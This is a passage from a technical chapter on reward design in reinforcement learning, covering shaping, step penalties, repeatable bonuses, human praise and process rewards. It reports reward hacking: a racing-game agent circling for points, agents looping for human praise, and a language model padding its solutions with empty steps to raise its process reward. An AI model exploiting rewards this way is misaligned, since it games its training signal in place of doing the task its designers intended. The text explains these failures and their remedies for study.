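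In the corridor, the first learner might well hover beside the goal, which would be good exploration. If it takes a random action one time in ten, it will enter cell 10 by accident in more than half of its episodes, and each time the second learner's data will include the reward of 1. This method requires training a second learner, and PPO couldn't use it because PPO learns from its own recent actions.

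Another difficulty arises when a task can end well or badly. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe a task in which an agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. Delivering the coffee ends the episode with a reward of 1, while stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the episode with no reward. They computed a potential from the stages of the task, with γ = 0.9. The potential was −0.9 before the agent had the coffee, −1 while it was carrying the coffee, and 0 at either ending.

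The agent then gets a reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee and 1.0 for breaking one afterwards, but only 0.09 a step for standing still without the coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that they can't give the bad ending a lower potential than the good one, because the guarantee requires all endings to have the same potential.

Over a whole episode, the bonus for breaking a decoration gives the agent no advantage, because standing still forever also adds up to 0.9. Delivering the coffee gives a reward of 2.0, which is 1 more than breaking a decoration at the same moment. But early in training, the agent sees a large reward for a failure it can reach in a few steps. Adding a constant to every potential except those of terminal states, so that the potentials become positive, would make the reward for breaking a decoration negative, although it would also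 reduce the reward for delivery.

No choice of potential can make breaking a decoration worse than never delivering the coffee, because the task reward is 0 in both cases. A designer who thinks breaking a decoration is worse has to add a penalty to the task reward. The penalty can change the best policy, for instance by making a longer route around the decorations worthwhile, but here that change is intended.

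### Wages and costs for every step

Adding the same constant c to every reward seems harmless, and in an endless task it is, since every policy gains c/(1 − γ). In an episode that ends after T steps, the constant adds

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

which depends on T. If c is positive, it acts as a wage and the agent gains by putting off the end. If c is negative, it acts as a cost and the agent gains by ending the episode sooner, even by failing.

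An agent can end up being rewarded for each extra step without anyone intending it. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In the methods they examined, a second network learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent receives a reward for steps that look like the expert's. One common formula for this reward is never negative, so an extra step never lowers the agent's total reward and often raises it.

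Their example has three states. The expert goes from the first to the second and then to the goal. At γ = 0.99, the reward is about 0.30 for the first step, about 0.48 for the second, and roughly 0 for stepping back from the second state to the first. The expert's route therefore has a return of 0.77. An agent that goes back once before finishing earns the first step's reward twice, for a return of 1.06. The direct route would have the higher return only if the first step's reward were less than about 0.01.

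Kostrikov and colleagues saw the same problem on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as fast as possible. With the positive reward, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations. On Hopper, where staying upright is most of the task, the positive reward helped. When they fixed the second network's output at a constant, so that the reward contained no information about the expert, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the reward has taught the agent anything specific.

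Even on Hopper, a reward at every step can keep an agent from making progress. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent with γ = 1 and no information about the time, and it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for being alive instead of hopping forward. A person who praises an agent for every good step gives it a similar reward.

A penalty for each step has the opposite effect. Suppose every step in the corridor carries a penalty of 0.2, and moving left from cell 0 now drops the agent through a trapdoor, which ends the episode with no reward. Walking to the goal returns 0.91 − 1.91 = −1.00, while falling through the trapdoor at once returns −0.20, so the agent does better by failing immediately. Without the trapdoor, the same penalty would be harmless, because reaching the goal would be the only way to stop the penalties. A step penalty that worked well on one map therefore needs checking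 again when someone adds a new way to fail.

The penalty for falling would have to exceed 0.80 to make finishing the better choice. But an agent that hasn't found the goal expects to lose 0.2 per step forever, a discounted total of 20, so the penalty would have to exceed 19.8 for wandering to look better than the trapdoor.

Poor exploration can also cause an early exit. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a classroom exercise on a grid with a goal eight steps from the start and a pit four steps away, whose reward students can change. With a small penalty for each step and γ = 0.95, the pit becomes the best choice only if its reward is above 7.774. But in one case below that threshold, where going to the goal would have returned 6.38 and falling into the pit only about 4.0, the trained agent still ended up in the pit. The pit was closer and ended each episode before the agent could discover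 the goal. In the exercise, the learned policy is compared with the best policy computed for the same rewards. If the best policy also goes to the pit, the reward needs changing; otherwise, the agent needs more exploration.

The per-step bonus and the per-step penalty both distort behaviour because they stop when the episode ends. Adding the discounted sum of the remaining steps to the last reward fixes this. For a constant per-step reward c, that sum is γc/(1 − γ). With the step penalty of 0.2, it adds −19.8 whether the agent reaches the goal or falls. Falling then returns −20 and finishing returns −19.09, so the difference is the discounted task reward. This is another form of the zero-potential rule, but it means that even successful episodes end with a large negative reward in the log.

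Kostrikov and colleagues use a version of this remedy in which the program learns a reward for the state after the episode ends and treats the agent as though it stayed there forever. They also tried using the same formula to add the whole amount to the last reward, but training was much less stable. With the learned reward, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that the agent may still not distinguish completing the task from ending the episode if an episode can end in several ways and most of the reward comes after the end. Toro Icarte and colleagues' agent had a similar problem with its decorations.

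A learning algorithm can have such a bias even if the designer's reward is correct, so it is worth testing the algorithm separately. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of tasks for this. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to prolong episodes does well on the first task and badly on the second, and one that tends to end them early does the reverse. Running only one task could therefore make a biased algorithm look excellent.

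### Tasks in which the agent should stay at the goal

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to stay near the goal. In the Farama Foundation's *Reach* task (FetchReach), a robot arm has to move its gripper to a target and hold it there indefinitely. The standard reward is 0 when the gripper is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. The task never terminates, but the program truncates each episode after 50 steps, or two seconds of simulated time.

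The agent can't escape the penalty of 1 per step by ending the episode early, because every episode lasts 50 steps. It can stop incurring the penalty only by reaching the target and staying there. Treating the truncation at step 50 as a termination makes an algorithm's estimates less accurate, but it doesn't let the agent end the episode sooner.

Ending the episode on success, as in the corridor, removes the agent's incentive to learn to hold the arm still, because an arm that sweeps through the target at full speed then gets the same return as one that stops there. The return for an arm that would have held its position stays the same, because all its later rewards would have been 0.

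Adding a safety limit that ends the episode when the gripper leaves the workspace is riskier. If the target is ten steps away, reaching it gives a return of −8.65 at γ = 0.99. If the edge of the workspace is three steps away, leaving gives −2.97, so the agent does better by leaving.

The Farama Foundation counts going out of bounds as a truncation when the boundary is only a physical restriction and not part of the task. The algorithm should then bootstrap, and an accurate estimate would include the penalties still to come. However, an accurate estimate is harder to get here than at a time limit. An agent that runs out of time in cell 9 has been in cell 9 at other times and has learned what follows. An arm that the program always resets at the boundary never acts from beyond it, so a table of estimates would keep its starting value for those states. If that value is 0, bootstrapping has the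 same effect as termination, and leaving the workspace still appears to bring the smallest total penalty. The designer could let the arm continue from outside for a few steps in some episodes, or penalize it on leaving by the amount it would otherwise avoid.

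## Bonuses that can be earned more than once

An agent can earn a reward for an event, such as touching a ball, passing a checkpoint or picking up an object, more than once if the event can be repeated. A robot can let go of a ball and touch it again, and a game may put a target back after the player has hit it. The agent can then keep collecting the bonus, but only until it finishes the task. Designers can miss this because they imagine the event happening once, which makes the reward look safer than one given at every step. A language model that earns a bonus for each tool call can likewise collect more reward by making more calls.

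### How often the event can recur

Suppose the corridor has a target in cell 5. Entering the cell while the target is there earns 0.5, and the target reappears 20 steps after each hit. By the formula for a repeated loop, c / (1 − γᵏ), an agent that stays nearby and hits the target every time it reappears earns, at γ = 0.99,

0.5 / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 2.75,

counted from the first hit. The goal is worth only 1.

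This comparison slightly favors the loop, because the agent also collects the first 0.5 when it passes through cell 5 on its way to the goal. The real choice comes just after a hit, when the agent can either reach cell 10 in five steps or wait for the next hit and all the later ones.

| Steps until the target reappears | Value counted from the first hit | Just after a hit: wait for more | Just after a hit: walk to the goal |
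|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.13 | 24.87 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 2.75 | 2.27 | 0.96 |
| 42 | 1.45 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

Waiting is the better choice for any delay of up to 42 steps, even though the whole task takes only ten. If the agent can undo the event itself, the delay is the number of steps it takes to undo and repeat it. When every entry into cell 5 earns a bonus, the agent can leave and re-enter in two steps.

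The behaviour also depends on what the program counts as one event. If a robot earns a reward for every step in which it touches a ball, it earns the most by pressing against the ball. If it earns the reward only when contact begins, it has to break contact before it can earn again, so it earns the most by tapping it repeatedly.

### A soccer robot and a racing boat

Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper on potential-based shaping reports a case from the 1990s involving a soccer-playing robot. As Forbes and colleagues retell it, the robot earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, adds that the robot was touching the ball as fast as it could.

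The experiment was probably the work of David Andre and Astro Teller, who entered a team of simulated players in the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), their paper on the team, doesn't mention a vibrating player. They evolved the players' programs by recombining and altering them, favouring the teams that scored best. The score for kicking improved only if the ball rolled a minimum distance, just far enough to be out of kicking range. A player therefore gained nothing by tapping the ball on the spot, and after a proper kick had to run after the ball before kicking it again. Andre and Teller might have added this rule after seeing players vibrate, though the rule doesn't prove that they did.

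The rule works by making each repetition take longer. With a bonus of 0.1, the corridor's two-step loop was worth 5.03, but collecting the same bonus every 20 steps is worth 0.55, which is less than a goal reward of 1. A bonus of 0.5 every 20 steps would still be too large.

The racing boat mentioned at the start is better documented. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), written by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark.

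The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its circuit to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. OpenAI gives no details of the human players, so the 20% is only a rough guide to how much the agent gained from the loop.

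OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or training on many racing games so that the agent could infer what such games usually reward. It thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. A simpler change would be to give points for each target only once. This would stop the agent from earning points indefinitely in the lagoon, but the agent would still have no reason to cross the finish line after hitting the last target, so the designer would also have to add a reward for finishing.

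Agents have also collected repeated rewards in other games. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an agent in *Elevator Action* that stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward each time. Another agent nudged a virtual pinball table so that the ball kept passing back and forth over a high-scoring switch. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent learned to make a key reappear, though it is unclear whether the designers intended this to be possible.

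### Paying once per episode

The most direct remedy is a flag that records whether the agent has already earned the bonus. The program clears the flag at each reset, because otherwise the bonus would disappear after the first episode. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) uses such a flag in a reward for simulated players. A player earns rewards for approaching the ball until it first gets within kicking distance, when it receives a large bonus. After that, it earns rewards for kicking or dribbling the ball towards the opponents' goal, and penalties for letting the ball get closer to its own goal or moving far from the ball.

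If the agent can't observe the flag, the same move from the same position gives different rewards at different times. Suppose the corridor gives 0.5 for the first entry into cell 5, and a Q-learner sees only its cell number. Let p be the share of its moves from cell 4 to cell 5 that earn the bonus. On average, such a move appears to earn 0.5p every time, so the estimates include an imaginary loop between the two cells. From cell 5, that loop appears to be worth

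0.99 × 0.5p / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 24.9p.

Walking on to the goal is worth 0.96, so turning back looks better as long as p, the fraction of these moves that earn the bonus, is at least 1 in 25. An agent that has always walked straight through cell 5 has p = 1, so it estimates a very high value for turning back. Once it starts looping, p falls, and so does the estimate. The program gives the bonus only once, but the agent may waste much of its training time trying to earn it again.

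The fix is to include the flag in the observation, so that the learner keeps separate estimates for "cell 4, bonus available" and "cell 4, bonus taken". This doubles the size of a table of estimates. Ten checkpoints have 1,024 combinations of flags if the agent can pass them in any order, but only 11 if the order is fixed. A neural network needs only one extra input per flag, but it still has to learn how each flag changes the value of a position.

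The agent could instead work out the flag from memory, and Murphy describes two common ways to do this. One gives the agent its last few observations together, which fails if the agent passed the checkpoint before the first of them. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. Recurrent networks often work well, but the program already stores the flag, so the designer has little reason to make the agent learn to reconstruct it.

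### Paying only for a new best

A best-so-far record applies the same idea to gradual progress. Suppose the corridor gives 0.1 for each cell beyond the farthest one the agent has reached in the episode. Walking straight to the goal returns 1.87, the same as with the one-sided progress reward. But walking to cell 9 and then stepping back and forth returns 0.865, down from 5.41 with the one-sided reward. From cell 9, the agent gets 1.1 for finishing and 0 for looping.

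Unlike a two-sided progress reward, a record doesn't penalize the agent for moving away from the goal, which helps when it has to do so to get around a wall. However, the agent receives no guidance until it beats its previous best, which may take a long time if the detour is long. The agent also has to observe the record, for the same reason it has to observe a flag, and the program has to start a new record whenever the goal moves.

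Rewarding each new record also rewards progress that doesn't last. If a robot arm has to leave a block on a target, it can throw the block so that it skims past the target, and it keeps the reward for that record even though the block ends up on the floor. Noisy sensors cause a milder version of this problem, because an occasional reading that puts the block closer to the goal than it really is earns reward early and leaves less for real progress. The total reward is bounded in both cases, so the agent can't keep collecting it indefinitely.

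### Charging for the reverse event

When the agent can undo a rewarded event, the designer can penalize it for doing so. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) describes agents trained to play a full game of football with rewards of 1 for scoring a goal, 0.2 for gaining possession of the ball and −0.2 for losing it. Suppose a player gains the ball, keeps it for ten steps, spends ten steps without it and repeats this cycle indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, the repeated cycle would be worth 1.10 without the penalty, more than a goal. With the penalty, it would be worth 0.105, less than the 0.2 for gaining the ball and keeping it.

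The penalty for losing the ball needs no hidden record, because the players can see who has the ball. But it must apply to every way of losing possession. If the program didn't apply it when the ball went out of play, a player could kick the ball out, win it back and collect another 0.2. The same table of rewards in *Diversity is Strength* includes 0.1 for a successful slide, with no matching penalty. A player that repeatedly lost the ball and won it back by sliding would gain about 0.1 per cycle from slides, before discounting. Whether this is possible in practice depends on the opponents.

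Some tasks require the agent to undo the event that earned the bonus. A robot that earns 0.2 for picking up a parcel and loses 0.2 for putting it down also loses 0.2 when it delivers the parcel, so the delivery reward has to be large enough to outweigh this penalty. If a target reappears by itself, the agent has not undone anything, so there is no action to penalize. The designer then needs a flag that records that the bonus has been earned, or a limit on the total bonus.

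### Limiting the total

Andre and Teller put such limits on their players' scores. Over a whole game, getting near the ball could add at most 0.001 points, kicking at most 0.01, and keeping the ball in the opponents' half at most 0.1. Each goal was worth 1 point, up to 10 in total, and winning instead of losing was worth 30. No amount of kicking could therefore make up for a missed goal. Once a team could score, the smaller terms had almost no effect, as Andre and Teller intended.

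This was easy to arrange because their method scored whole games. When rewards arrive step by step, either the program has to track how much the agent has already earned, or each bonus has to be small enough to be harmless even if the agent earns it as many times as possible. *ELLA* (2021) uses small bonuses for agents that follow written instructions, giving them a bonus λ for completing simpler instructions along the way. If λ is small enough, any failed attempt returns less than any attempt under an optimal policy.

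In the corridor with a 50-step limit, a bonus available on every second step from the start could add up to 19.8λ. To keep this below 0.914, the discounted value of walking straight to the goal, λ has to be less than about 0.046. If a λ this small has no effect on learning, the designer can multiply λ and the task reward by the same constant, as *ELLA* recommends. The limit on λ only makes failed attempts worth less than walking straight to the goal, so an agent could still collect bonuses until just before the deadline and then finish. *ELLA* therefore also requires that the bonuses create no new optimal policies.

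### Reward machines

With several stages, separate flags become hard to check. Toro Icarte and colleagues propose a reward machine, a small automaton that keeps track of which stages are complete. After each step, a labelling function detects which relevant events have occurred. The machine then moves to its next state and gives the reward attached to that change. For a corridor with a checkpoint in cell 5, the machine needs two states besides the end:

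| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint not reached | Agent enters cell 5 | Checkpoint reached | 0.5 |
| Checkpoint reached | Agent enters cell 5 | Checkpoint reached | 0 |
| Checkpoint reached | Agent enters cell 10 | End | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and gives no reward. The agent observes both its cell and the machine state, so the reward no longer depends on past events it can't see. Ordinary learning algorithms therefore apply.

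Writing out the machine doesn't remove loops by itself. In the coffee-delivery task, suppose a designer adds 0.2 for picking up the coffee and an arrow back to the first state if the agent spills it. Picking up and spilling coffee then earns 0.2 each time. But this loop is visible in the diagram, and the designer can check every cycle in a small machine by adding up its rewards. That is much easier than searching through all the paths an agent might take in the environment. (If the designer turns the machine's states into potentials, the endings still need a potential of 0.)

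The machine also reduces the extra experience the agent needs to learn about the added states. The program has access to the machine's rules, so it can compute the reward a step would have earned in every machine state. A single move from cell 4 to cell 5 can teach the agent about both the case where the bonus is still available and the case where it isn't. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these computed steps counterfactual experiences and use them with off-policy algorithms.

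A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. It can reward the first three visits to a room, but it can't give a different reward for each of an unlimited number of visits. Exploration bonuses often depend on such counts, and methods like the one in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) are designed to add these bonuses without changing the best policy.

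### A single payment can still favour a worse route

Even a bonus that the agent can earn only once may change which route is best. Suppose a second passage from cell 0 to cell 10 takes 20 steps instead of ten, and a checkpoint on its tenth step gives a one-time bonus of 0.5.

| Route | Task reward, discounted | Bonus, discounted | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, no checkpoint | 0.914 | 0 | 0.914 |
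| Twenty steps, with the checkpoint | 0.826 | 0.457 | 1.283 |

The agent should take the longer route. It would do so even if the whole route took 78 steps, with the checkpoint still on the tenth. In the 20-step case, the shorter route would be best only if the bonus were below about 0.096. The fault would not show up in the success rate, because the agent reaches the goal in every episode.

The bonus distorts the choice because only one route earns it. In a grid task that Klassen describes from the 1999 paper, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before it can finish, so every successful route includes all of them. The state includes the flags the agent has collected, and each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps to the goal.

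Potential-based shaping also solves the problem in the corridor with two passages. The designer gives every state after the checkpoint a potential of 0.5, except the goal, which has 0. The agent earns 0.495 at the checkpoint, then loses 0.005 on each of the next nine steps and 0.5 when it reaches the goal. After discounting, these rewards add up to zero, so the shorter route is best again.

Even when all routes pass the checkpoint, a plain bonus can change which route is best, because discounting favours reaching the checkpoint early. With a bonus of 0.5, a 15-step route that reaches the checkpoint on step 5 has a return of 1.349, while a 14-step route that reaches it on step 12 has a return of 1.325. *NFQ2.0* (2025) raises the same concern about swinging up a pole on a moving cart. A cost that falls as the pole rises might favour a policy that gains height quickly over one that gains height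 more slowly but reaches the target area sooner. If speed is the main aim, the paper recommends a cost based only on the time taken to reach the target area, although the agent then wastes many episodes before it first finds that area.

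## Rewards given by people and by learned models

Some rewards come from a person who judges an agent's behaviour step by step, or from a neural network trained on such judgements. The designer then has no formula for working out in advance how much reward the agent could collect by repeating a loop of actions. Both kinds of reward can give an agent more for approaching a goal than for reaching it, because people approve of steps in the right direction and the learning algorithm adds up those approvals.

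### Praise from a human trainer

People who train agents tend to praise more than they punish. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) collected evidence of this from earlier experiments. In one, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst. In two others, on Tetris and Mountain Car, 45 of 46 trainers did so over the whole session, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

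If an agent can walk in a circle and collect an average of 0.5 per step in praise, its discounted return is about 50 at γ = 0.99. If each key press counts as 1, the trainer would have to press the key about fifty times when the agent reaches the goal to match that return. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. They had already described the problem in a conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012).

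In a test of the idea, online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers had one key for reward (1) and one for punishment (−1), and chose for themselves what to reward. A program learned to predict each trainer's rewards and recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per move, so the robot nearly always followed the best policy for the rewards predicted so far. Any failure to reach the water was therefore due to the reward rather than slow learning.

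Each trainer worked with one of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after the robot had reached the water five times or after 300 steps. The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots reached the water all five times. Only 7 to 10 trainers worked with each value, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). Of the 42 learned reward functions, 35 had at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who gave more punishment than reward, half created one.

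Trainers adapted to the robot. At γ = 0 all of them gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the discount factor from the effect of the trainer's response to it. Before the grid experiment, Knox and Stone had done an analysis that avoids this difficulty, in which they took 19 reward functions learned from an older Mountain Car study and changed only γ. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them produced the worst possible performance, and at γ = 1 all 19 did. The agents collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. However, the Mountain Car trainers had taught agents with γ = 0 and might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead. The grid experiment therefore let trainers respond to each discount factor.

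An agent with γ = 0 avoids positive circuits because it compares only immediate rewards, so it steps away from the goal only if that step earns more praise than a step towards it. However, the trainer has to teach every move, because the agent learns which action people like in each place but not where it is supposed to end up.

### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone's other remedy was to make the task continuing. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start, and the learning algorithm counted the rewards on the next trip as consequences of having arrived, so the robot no longer lost future praise by reaching the goal.

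In the corridor, with a reward of 0.1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back, the best loop has a return of 5.41 and finishing once has a return of 1.87. If entering cell 10 puts the agent back in cell 0, it can collect the 1.87 again every ten steps, for a total return of about 19.6. Finishing repeatedly would beat looping even if the goal gave no reward, because an agent that keeps walking forward gets 0.1 on every step, while a looping agent gets it on every second step.

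In a repeat of the grid experiment with 107 trainers, the robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, though those at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success and learned more about the task. Of the 19 robots trained successfully at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the water from all ten cells off the usual route. When an obstacle blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 12 at γ = 1, 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, and none at lower values.

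How well the remedy works depends on how the agent learns. When Knox and Stone replaced the sweep over all cells with a search that mostly updated cells near the robot, the median time to the first arrival rose from 70 steps to 250. The robot had received praise in places it had visited, while its estimates for unvisited places were still at their starting value of 0, so it stayed in the places it knew. Most algorithms for larger tasks also update mainly nearby states.

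Where the trainer gives praise also matters. Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives a reward of w for every step that ends in cell 8 or 9. Hovering earns more than finishing once w exceeds 0.01 in the ordinary version and about 0.13 in the continuing version. A trainer who gets excited near the goal can exceed even the higher threshold.

### Praise as information

A trainer whose rewards lead a learner to repeat a loop of actions may still understand the task correctly. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two accounts of what people mean by feedback. They may intend a reward as something for the learner to collect, or as a message that its last action was correct. A learner that interprets rewards as messages can learn the whole task from feedback that would make a reward-collecting learner go in circles.

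In one experiment, 39 people were asked to train virtual dogs on a square of nine tiles. A dog had to walk from the bottom-left tile to a house at the top right, along the left and top edges, without entering the four garden tiles. For each of 24 separate moves, the trainer chose a response on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Afterwards the trainers judged which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would accept. According to these judgements, 36 of the 39 had rewarded moves in a way that would make it worthwhile for a dog to keep walking in a loop.

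One such loop runs up the left edge, along the top, down through the garden and back to the start. It earned an average reward of 1.20 per circuit, even though it includes two moves that trainers usually punished. Measured by the steps still needed to leave the garden and reach the house, four moves in the loop each bring the dog one step closer, and two together take it four steps further away, because the second move into the garden loses three steps. A trainer who gives 1 for each right move and −1 for each wrong one therefore rewards the dog four times and punishes it twice. Rewarding moves this way would be harmless in the corridor, where every step back undoes exactly one step forward.

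About as many trainers instead rewarded any move onto a path tile, whatever its direction, so a dog can keep collecting rewards by walking back and forth along the path.

Ho and colleagues found that people kept praising intermediate steps after the learner had mastered them. They showed other trainers a dog whose improvement was programmed in advance. After two days of perfect performance, the loop through the garden still yielded an average reward of 0.67. After seven, it yielded 0.19, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero, though trainers still rewarded the correct steps on the path.

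In the last set of experiments, the learners responded to the feedback. Some maximized the total reward, and others inferred from each piece of feedback which behaviour the trainer wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but had far more success in getting the second kind into the house. They didn't reduce their rewards when learners exploited those rewards. A simulated trainer taught the reward-maximizing learners the whole task by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing moves backwards or into the garden. The result with human trainers held when the screen showed a child instead of a dog.

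These were small tasks with paid online participants, and a professional animal trainer might do better. Still, a designer who collects step-by-step approval should probably treat it as evidence about which actions are right. Knox and Stone's agent with γ = 0 nearly does this, because it picks the action with the highest expected praise without adding up praise over time.

### Learned rewards that pay in advance

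Many systems learn a reward function from comparisons. People watch two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one, and a model learns to assign rewards so that the preferred clips have higher totals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* identifies a flaw in this procedure. People often prefer a clip because of what they expect to happen after it ends, but the model can fit that preference only by rewarding something inside the clip.

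If one clip from the corridor shows a move from cell 8 to cell 9 and another shows a move from cell 8 to cell 7, almost anyone would prefer the first, even though neither contains any task reward. The model therefore learns to reward cell 9 more than cell 7. The paper proves that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if people compare single moves from the same state and choose according to the rewards in each clip plus the true value of its last state. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

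In the corridor, the value of cell 9 is 1 and that of cell 8 is 0.99. An agent rewarded with these amounts on every visit would collect about 99.5 by moving between the two cells forever, compared with 1 for finishing. Even a reward that included only slightly more than 1% of the value would make moving between them better than finishing. The undetermined constant is a further hazard in a task that ends, because it adds a fixed bonus or penalty to every step.

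The paper's example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it is M/20, or 5, instead of −1. Going round then earns (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 on every step, the worst result possible in this environment. A learned reward of just under 1 in the intermediate state, less than 1% of the goal's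 reward, would be enough to keep it there.

Making this task continuing would not fix the problem, because the task already never ends. After reaching the water, Knox and Stone's robot could quickly return to states that earned high praise, whereas this agent faces a hundred steps without reward. The paper gives two conditions for the problem: the states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some state with high value but a poor reward of its own is easy to revisit. It proves the result only for the three-state example and leaves a general theorem to later work.

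Some evidence comes from video games. The paper describes a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent trained with a learned reward function on *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, an agent kept collecting learned reward by moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching him. The paper also describes a hypothetical automated therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Curing the patient would end those rewards, so the therapist might never move on to longer exercises.

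Asking people about the action instead of the state could help. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the corridor, each step right has an advantage of 0 and a step back from cell 9 has −0.02, so a loop loses reward. Using the advantage as the reward amounts to adding potential-based shaping to the task reward, with the true value as the potential. But finishing also earns only 0, so if an error raised the loop's total by slightly more than 0.02, looping would earn more than finishing. According to the same paper, Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly in a set of tasks with endings.

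### Scores for each step of a language model's reasoning

A language model that solves a mathematics problem writes its solution in steps. An outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is correct. A process reward scores the steps, usually with a process reward model, a second network trained to judge whether each step is correct. If the training algorithm adds the step scores without discounting, ten steps that each score 0.9 total 9 and a hundred total 90, while the reward for a correct answer is 1 in both cases.

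In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Adding process rewards to the outcome reward led to lower final accuracy than using the outcome reward alone. The solutions also grew longer and contained many more steps.

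In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It began with short steps such as "Establish formula." and "Solve.", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although they contained no mathematics. It kept adding steps, and by the end each was a single word or emoji. The total return was 146.42.

The process reward model's scores reflected the decline, with only 0.20 for the emoji and 0.13 for the word "nothing". But these scores were still positive, so every extra step raised the total. A more accurate model would have reduced the reward for padding, but not eliminated it unless it gave useless steps exactly 0. Gao and colleagues confirmed the pattern with artificial solutions. When they added nonsense to a correct solution or repeated a step in the middle, the total rose above the original's.

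Because of how they obtained the scores, the problem is similar to that of the learned rewards above. They labelled the training steps automatically by having a model continue from each step many times and using the results to estimate how good the step was. A high score therefore means that success is likely from that step, so giving the score as a reward at every step rewards the same expected success repeatedly.

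### Keeping the total bounded

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. In the one they call Clip, a step earns

min(score − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and the emoji loses 0.70. No number of extra steps can raise the total, although padding that scores above the threshold costs nothing either. If the threshold is too high, nearly every step carries a cost, and the model gains by writing as few as possible.

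Their other repair, Delta, sets each reward to the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps and drops the last step's score. The scores in between cancel, so the total stays bounded however long the solution is. This resembles potential-based shaping without discounting but lacks its guarantee, because the amount left over depends on a step the model wrote rather than only on the question. Gao and colleagues report that both repairs stabilized training for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

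Six months later, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributed the problem to summing the step scores. The paper observed that people who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions usually judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step, whereas training on the sum rewards a high total. One of its examples is a nine-step attempt at a geometry problem, with three planning steps followed by six solution steps that end in a wrong answer.

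| Step | Score | Credit from summing | Credit weighted towards the worst steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
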